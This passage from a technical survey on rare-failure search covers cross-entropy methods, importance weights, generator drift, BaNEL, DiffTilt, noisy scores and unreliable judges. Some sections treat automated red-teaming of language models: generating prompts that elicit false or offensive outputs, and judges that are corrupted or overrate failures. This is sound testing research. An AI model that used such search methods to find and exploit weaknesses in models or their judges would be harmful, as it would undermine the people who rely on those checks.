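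Arief and colleagues propose calculating an upper bound on the failure probability instead of estimating it directly. Their method assumes that making a failing case more extreme in every respect never makes it safe. If a test is safe, then all cases that are milder in every respect must be safe too, so every failure lies in the region that remains. A neural network gives this region a simpler boundary that still encloses all of it. An optimiser finds the most likely point in each part of the region, and the tester samples around these points. A poor network makes the bound looser but not wrong. The assumption is plausible for a car following another that brakes increasingly hard. It doesn't fit a sequence of sensor errors that can cancel out, and it has no clear meaning for prompts.

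### Which remedies address which cause

Most of the usual remedies help with one or two of these causes, and none of them reliably finds an isolated type.

| Remedy | Shrinking spread | Generator too simple | Random drift | Isolated type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weights | helps, with enough samples | no | helps | no |
| Smoothing | only if the spread changes more slowly than the mean | no | helps | no |
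| Wider elite fraction | makes it worse | no | helps somewhat | no |
| Reference samples in each round | very little | no | very little | as much as random testing |
| Several independent runs | no | if they end on different types | helps | as much as more first rounds |
| Diversity terms, more components | partly | helps | helps, if they can tell types apart | no |

Importance weights stop drift from accumulating, because the weighted refit in every round targets the true proportions of failure types. But reweighting can't restore a type that has no samples. The weights can also be so uneven that the fit depends on only a few samples, especially when each test case consists of hundreds of numbers.

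**Smoothing**, which averages the new parameters with the old ones, slows drift. *Sharp Bounds for Genetic Drift* shows that if the new parameters get a weight of a, drift takes time proportional to 1/a². A weight of 0.1 therefore makes drift a hundred times slower but the search only about ten times slower, which is a net benefit to the tester. In the Gaussian example, however, smoothing the mean and the spread equally leaves the total distance the mean can travel at 2.98, because the spread shrinks more slowly but each step is smaller. Replacing the mean in full while moving the spread only a tenth of the way raises that limit to about 30.

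**A wider elite fraction** sounds like a safe way to preserve variety, but for an unweighted Gaussian it lowers the limit:

| Elite fraction | Farthest the mean can travel |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.87 |
| 10% | 2.98 |
| 35% | 2.28 |
| 50% | 2.01 |

A wider elite fraction shrinks the spread less in each round, but it reduces the mean's movement even more. It also slows drift because it keeps more elites. With 1,000 samples per round and a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, drift takes about 23 times as long as the ideal search at an elite fraction of 10%, and about 35 times as long at 50%. Drawing more samples per round slows drift without lowering the limit on how far the mean can move.

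For searches that stall on a slope, Zhang, Qian and colleagues change the shape of the Gaussian instead. Their generator keeps the fitted mean and spread but has a longer tail in the direction the mean has been moving. At an elite fraction of 35%, this raises the limit from 2.28 to 4.12. On 24 standard test functions, it significantly improved a Gaussian search in five of six settings, and the gain was largest when the search started far from the optimum. Methods that widen the spread along the direction of movement did better, and adding the longer tail to two of them made no detectable difference.

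**Reference samples** cap the importance weights, but they don't repair an estimate that has missed a failure type. If a tenth of the 10,000 samples in the two-sided example with γ = 4 and k = 1 come from the reference distribution, there is a 3% chance that they include a lower failure. The other 97% of the time, the estimate stays at about half the true value. When a lower failure appears, its weight is about 10, and the estimate jumps to 16 times the true value. The tester can at least tell from the jump that something is missing.

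If a separate batch of n random tests contains no failure outside the known types, the types the search missed have a total probability below 3/n with 95% confidence. For 100,000 tests, that limit is 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is useful if the known failures have a total probability of 10⁻³ but too loose to be useful if their total is 10⁻⁶.

**Several independent runs** help when the type that survives depends on chance. If each run ends on one of two types with equal probability, five runs all end on the same one 6% of the time. If a run ends on the less common type only 10% of the time, it takes 22 runs for a 90% chance of seeing it. The tester can combine the final generators into one mixture and apply importance weights to that. A hundred runs with 10,000 samples each in the first round amount to a million random tests, which have a 63% chance of finding an isolated type of probability 10⁻⁶. Runs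 that share the same bias will agree, so agreement between runs is weak evidence that no type is missing.

**Diversity terms and extra components** are the main remedy for a generator that is too simple. *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) starts with about 20 components and removes those that prove redundant, so the tester doesn't have to guess the number of failure types. It also adds a heavy-tailed component, which proposes extreme cases more often than a Gaussian would. This component's share falls as the search goes on, so it mostly helps find types early. Moss proposes placing a separate component on every elite and improving each one with its own small search, using a model's predicted scores instead of real runs. He also warns that the method depends on a starting spread wide enough to cover all the cases of interest.

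Li and colleagues used a term of this kind for language models, penalizing prompts that an earlier generator would often write. The penalty made the prompts more varied, but a generator can satisfy it by rewording prompts that all trigger the same failure. A tester who wants different failures has to measure variety in what the system does wrong. Even then, the penalty can only push the search away from what it has already found, not guide it toward an isolated failure.

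## When scores are uninformative, noisy or wrong

The generator learns only from how the scores rank its samples. If all the samples score the same, it learns nothing. If the ranking is wrong, the generator learns to produce the wrong cases, and each further round makes them more common.

### When every case passes

A pass/fail score gives every sample in a batch without failures the same value, so there are no elites to retrain on. The algorithm of Kim and colleagues then leaves its generator unchanged, which amounts to random testing. *Learning from failure to tackle extremely hard problems* (Lee and Fanti, 2025) points out that reinforcement learning stalls too, because rewards of zero produce gradients of zero.

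The passing cases still show where not to look. Lee, Amos and Fanti (2025), in *BaNEL*, retrain a generator on this information alone. They built the method to find rare successes, such as a proof or a useful drug molecule, so their "failed attempts" correspond to cases that a system under test passes. For a tester, it works like this:

1. Draw m cases from the generator and run the system on them. If one fails, stop.
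2. Train a second model, g, on the m passing cases.
3. Draw a larger number of new cases, f·m, from the generator, and rank them by p₀(x)/g(x) without running the system.
4. Keep the m cases with the highest ratios and run the system on those.
5. Reset the generator to its original weights and train it on the m kept cases. Go back to step 2 unless one of them failed.

The update rule is

q_new(x) ∝ q_old(x) · 1[p₀(x)/g(x) ≥ τ],

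where τ is the lowest ratio among the kept cases. A low ratio means that a case resembles those the system has already passed. Lee and colleagues note that this is the elite selection of the cross-entropy method, with the ratio in place of the score. The elite fraction is 1/f. The reset in step 5 is there to preserve variety, since a few hundred samples are too few to represent everything the generator should still propose.

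Suppose the rejected cases make up a share R of the generator's output and fail with probability p_R. The new failure rate is then

(p − R·p_R)/(1 − R),

which is an improvement whenever the rejected cases fail less often than average. Even a perfect filter can't raise the failure rate by more than a factor of f per round.

Until the system under test fails a case, the update doesn't depend on which system is being tested. Two different autopilots that pass the same cases would lead to the same next generator. The method is therefore a search for unusual cases, and it works only if failures are unusual in a way that g can detect.

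Lee and colleagues compared it with random network distillation (RND), which also rewards a generator for unfamiliar samples. In one task, a model trained on handwritten zeros had to produce a six. In another, a real search for failures, one small language model wrote addition questions with numbers of up to ten digits and a second one answered them. Each search could check 7,500 samples, in 30 rounds of 250. The table shows the best rate each method reached, averaged over five runs.

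| Task | Original rate | RND | BaNEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw a six | 8 × 10⁻²⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻²³ | 1.1 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Find addition errors | 0.04% | 0.08% | 11.1% |
| Find addition errors, no leading zeros | 0.04% | 0.05% | 2.9% |

The first result is a 13,500-fold improvement, but the model would still never produce a six in practice. The addition results are more useful. Random testing would have found about three errors in 7,500 questions, so Lee and colleagues removed any errors from the training data to imitate a rarer failure. A few good runs raised the averages; the medians were lower, at 4.9% with leading zeros and 0.9% without.

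The search revealed that the model struggles with numbers that start with zeros and sums that carry a digit through many columns. When the researchers wrote scripts to generate questions with each pattern, the model got at least 99% of them wrong. Lee and Fanti suggest that it fails on leading zeros because its training data contained none. Questions with leading zeros would be extremely rare under p₀, so the carrying errors are more relevant to ordinary use.

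The filter alone can't explain the addition results. It kept 97% of candidates in each round (f = 1.032), so 30 rounds of exact updates could have raised the failure rate at most 2.6-fold, but the rate rose 278-fold. Most of the gain probably came from imperfect refitting on 250 samples, which let the generator drift to questions that weren't in its training data. The filter seems to have steered that drift, because training g for longer gave much better results when leading zeros were forbidden.

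The published rates are also peaks that the researchers identified afterwards. The rate usually rises and then falls, and they measured it on 60,000 samples, eight times the sample budget of the whole search. A tester can't predict when the rate will peak, but has less need to after the first failure, because the ordinary loop can then learn from that failure.

The test used six school mathematics problems that a small version of the language model Qwen almost always got wrong. The method found correct answers more often than RND on four of them, matched RND on another with about a sixth of the checks, and did worse on the last.

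A finer score is a better remedy when one exists. For example, a tester who can see a language model's output probabilities can score each question by the probability of a wrong answer, which differs between questions even when the model answers them all correctly.

### When the score ranks cases badly

A true score puts every failure above every passing case. A predicted score may not, and searches often use predictions to save runs. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* presents a method that relies on a predicted score and never retrains its generator. A diffusion model learns once, from random runs, to generate inputs together with the behaviour they cause. A second network learns to predict the score from a first batch of 4 to 16 runs. The search then repeats these steps:

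1. Generate a set of candidates, nudging each denoising step towards a higher predicted score.
2. Pick one candidate at random, favouring high predictions.
3. Run the system on its input. If the system fails, stop.
4. Add the result to the data and retrain the score network.

The simulator receives only the input, so any failure it reports is real, even if the prediction was wrong.

The aim is to sample from the tilted distribution

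q(x) = p₀(x) · e^(βS(x))/Z,

where Z is the average of e^(βS) over p₀ and β sets the strength of the tilt. Of all distributions with at least the same average score, this one is closest to p₀ in Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is also what the K-choice retraining of Ferbach and colleagues produces after β rounds when K is unlimited. Steering can therefore do in one step what retraining does in many, provided that the predictions are good.

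Tilting raises the failure rate exactly when the average of e^(βS) is higher among failures than among passing cases. The DiffTilt paper also proves that tilting can't lower the failure rate if, for every level s, a failure is at least as likely as a passing case to score above s. This second condition depends only on how the scores rank the samples.

That is stricter than it sounds. Suppose one case in a million fails and has a predicted score of 1, while nearly all passing cases score 0. But the network overrates one passing case in 10,000 and gives it 1.2. Failures outrank 99.99% of passing cases, yet a strong tilt still goes wrong:

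| β | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.014% |
| 9 | 0.14% |
| 20 | 0.018% |
| 50 | 0.00005% |

Elite selection using the same predictions would do no better. With ρ = 0.1, three ideal rounds would raise the failure rate to 0.1%, and the fourth would discard every failure. DiffTilt is partly protected because it runs the cases it picks, and the results can correct the score network's overestimates.

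The paper's formal assumption about the score appears to contain a misprint. According to the text, high scores should go with failure, but the inequality beside it puts the highest passing score above the highest failing score. No proof depends on this inequality. A similar slip in one corollary matters more. It states that the failure rate approaches 100% if the lowest failing score exceeds the lowest passing score, but the example above meets that condition (1 against 0) and its failure rate falls to zero. The proof requires the lowest failing score to exceed the *highest* passing score, which is how the paper states the condition elsewhere. If the gap between these two scores is m, a failure of probability 10⁻⁶ makes up at least half the samples once βm reaches 13.8.

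The benchmarks compare DiffTilt with FReaK, which fits a simplified model of the system and searches it by optimisation. These are some of the results, with ten runs per test and a first batch of 16:

| Test | FReaK: successes, simulations | DiffTilt: successes, simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission, engine speed | 10, 2.1 | 10, 10.6 |
| Transmission, road speed | 10, 4.8 | 0 |
| Transmission, first gear | 10, 8.7 | 0 |
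| Five cars, spacing of all pairs | 10, 110.5 | 10, 18.1 |
| Five cars, hardest rule | 10, 176.7 | 3, 25.3 |
| Tractor-trailer, tight tolerance | 1, 133 | 10, 30.9 |
| Tractor-trailer, narrow parking | 10, 50.8 | 10, 46.6 |

DiffTilt failed on two of the four gear rules because many different inputs produced identical scores, which could not guide the search. On the hardest car rule, DiffTilt had at most 46 simulations per run, far fewer than FReaK used.

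These counts exclude the 4,000 example runs used to train the diffusion model. One model serves all six rules for the cars, but FReaK found violations of all six with about 350 simulations in total. DiffTilt therefore needs fewer simulations overall only if the example runs already exist or the tester has many more rules to check. In the tractor-trailer tests, a "failure" means reaching a parking position, and DiffTilt found one in every run. However, DiffTilt used a more detailed score based on the whole trajectory, while FReaK could use only the formal rule, so the advantage may come as much from the score as from the method.

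The paper also argues that generating inputs and behaviour together works better than choosing an input first, because a failure may need both a rare input and a rare response to it. But it proves that the two approaches have the same target distribution when the system is deterministic. The transmission and the tractor-trailer are deterministic, so those tests give little evidence on whether generating inputs and behaviour together works better.

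### Noisy scores

A case can score differently when the tester runs it again, because other drivers behave randomly or because a judge gives the same reply a 7 and then a 9. The loop keeps the cases with the highest measured scores, so its elites' scores are partly due to luck. Suppose true scores and noise are both Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The top tenth of cases by measured score appear to average 2.5 above the mean, but their true scores average only 1.24 above it. Without noise, the top tenth would average 1.76 above the mean.

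Noise does more harm when the search saves its best cases, because a lucky score can keep a poor case in the pool indefinitely. Fackeldey and Schütte, whose main convergence proofs assume exact scores, also analyse this problem. They recommend running a case several times and averaging. If the noise has a spread of σ and thin tails, then telling apart two cases whose true scores differ by Δ, with an error probability of at most δ, takes

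r = (2σ²/Δ²) · ln(2/δ)

runs of each. For σ = 2, Δ = 1 and δ = 5%, that is 30 runs, and for half the gap it is 118.

They tested this on their OneMax problem with strings of 30 digits. The score was the number of ones plus Gaussian noise, and the target was a string with at least 28 ones. The table shows the share of searches that returned such a string, with the average number of evaluations in brackets.

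| Noise, σ | Score each string once | Eight evaluations each | Repeat only when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46% (107) | 100% (1,037) | 100% (273) |
| 2 | 4% (105) | 100% (1,210) | 96% (371) |
| 3 | 0% (102) | 99% (1,558) | 72% (594) |

The search without repeats stopped early because noise had pushed a score past the target. With σ = 3, its strings had only 22.9 ones on average. The adaptive version scores each new string twice, then rescores the current best string up to 60 times if it seems to have reached the target. This avoids most of the repeat scoring, but at the highest noise level 60 repeats were too few to confirm every success.

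Averages are unreliable when the noise has heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are fairly common, because one bad reading can outweigh dozens of good ones. A standard alternative is the median of means, which splits the repeats into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. In theory, it needs only a finite variance, though the bound that Fackeldey and Schütte use requires 16 times as many runs as the formula above. Another option is a sign test, which counts how many repeats score above the target and accepts the case once the count shows that more than half of all possible repeats would. It works for any noise that is symmetric around zero, even noise with no finite average.

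| Noise | Average | Median of means | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 95% (465) | 95% (412) | 99% (594) |
| Heavy tails, finite variance (t, 3 degrees of freedom) | 43% (463) | 30% (336) | 99% (727) |
| Infinite variance (t, 2 degrees of freedom) | 19% (313) | 11% (209) | 99% (921) |
| No finite average (Cauchy) | 0% (160) | 0% (63) | 98% (3,368) |

The median of means did no better than the plain average, even where the variance was finite. Fackeldey and Schütte attribute this to the margin of error they used with it, which they calculated from the typical spread of the readings. That margin does not account for outliers, so the search relied on its estimates too soon. The sign test remained reliable throughout, but it used nearly six times as many evaluations under the most extreme noise as under Gaussian noise.

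Repeating a test isn't always worth the extra runs. If the system itself behaves randomly, a crash that happened by chance is still a real failure, and a tester who wants only one example can stop there. Repeats matter when the measurement is noisy, or when the generator should learn which cases fail reliably.

### When the judge is wrong

Repeating a test doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time. Suppose one case in 100,000 is a real failure, and a judge catches every failure but also wrongly flags one case in 10,000. In every 100,000 cases it flags 11, and ten of those (91%) are false alarms.

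| Share of cases wrongly flagged | False alarms among flagged cases |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 99% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 91% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 50% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 9% |

The same judge would be fine for common failures. Perez and colleagues' classifier flagged 3.7% of the chatbot's answers as offensive. If its false-alarm rate were 10⁻⁴, false alarms would make up only 0.3% of those flags.

Retraining can remove random false alarms but not repeatable ones. If the judge makes the same mistakes every time, a generator fitted perfectly to the flagged cases has an apparent failure rate of 100% and a true one of 9%, and further rounds don't change the mixture. False alarms have risen from 0.01% of generated cases to 91%, but real failures have also become about 9,000 times as common, so the search is still useful to someone who checks the results. If the judge errs at random, the false alarms are ordinary cases, and it will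 flag almost none of them the next time. After a second round, about 99.9% of the flagged cases are real failures.

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, study the repeatable kind of error. They extend the K-choice model of Ferbach and colleagues by letting a share φ of the choices follow a corrupted score, S̃, instead of the true score, S. For unlimited K, their update implies that the average of e^S changes in each round by

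(1 − φ) · V/A + φ · C/Ã,

where A and V are the average and variance of e^S, Ã is the average of e^S̃, and C is the covariance between e^S and e^S̃. If the corrupted score tends to rise with the true one, C is positive and the average keeps improving. If C is negative, the average can fall.

Even a poor judge can have a positive covariance. The judge with 91% false alarms has one at the start, because it flags real failures more often than other cases. If that judge makes all the choices (φ = 1), the failure rate rises every round but never exceeds 9%. At that point every sample is flagged, so the score no longer varies and C is zero.

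Wei and Zhang tested the effect of corrupted choices on an image generator trained on ten classes of small photographs. They ranked the classes, with aeroplanes first, and created pairwise comparisons from the ranking. A scoring model trained on these comparisons selected 25,000 of the 50,000 images the generator produced in each round. With correct comparisons, aeroplanes became steadily more common. They then reversed the 20% of comparisons whose reversal would do the most damage. The generator shifted to the least preferred classes, and its average true score fell round after round. Reversing a random 20% did much less harm, although the results varied widely between runs.

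The images looked about as good as before, so checking whether samples are realistic would not have exposed the problem. Adding real photographs to the training data didn't fix it. They pulled the mix of classes back towards the original photographs, but not towards the preferred ones. In a failure search, ordinary cases from p₀ would probably similarly dilute the false alarms without teaching the generator which flags were wrong.

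The search favours samples that the judge overrates, even when no adversary is picking the most damaging errors. Language-model searches are especially vulnerable because the judge is often another model. In Li and colleagues' search for false statements, the judge was the model under test. The templated mathematics questions avoid this problem because a formula gives the correct answer.

Where there is no formula, a second judge helps if it makes different mistakes. Suppose one in 11 cases flagged by the first judge is real. If the second judge catches all the real failures and repeats only a tenth of the false alarms, half of the cases that both judges flag are real. People can also check a sample of the flagged cases in each round. If 9 of 100 are real, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 4% to 16%. Training only on confirmed failures keeps false alarms out of the training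 data, but collecting 100 elites would take about 1,100 checks.

To find failures that the judge misses, someone has to check cases that it passed, because those failures won't be among the flagged cases. A failure type with a probability of 10⁻⁵ turns up about once in 100,000 passed cases.
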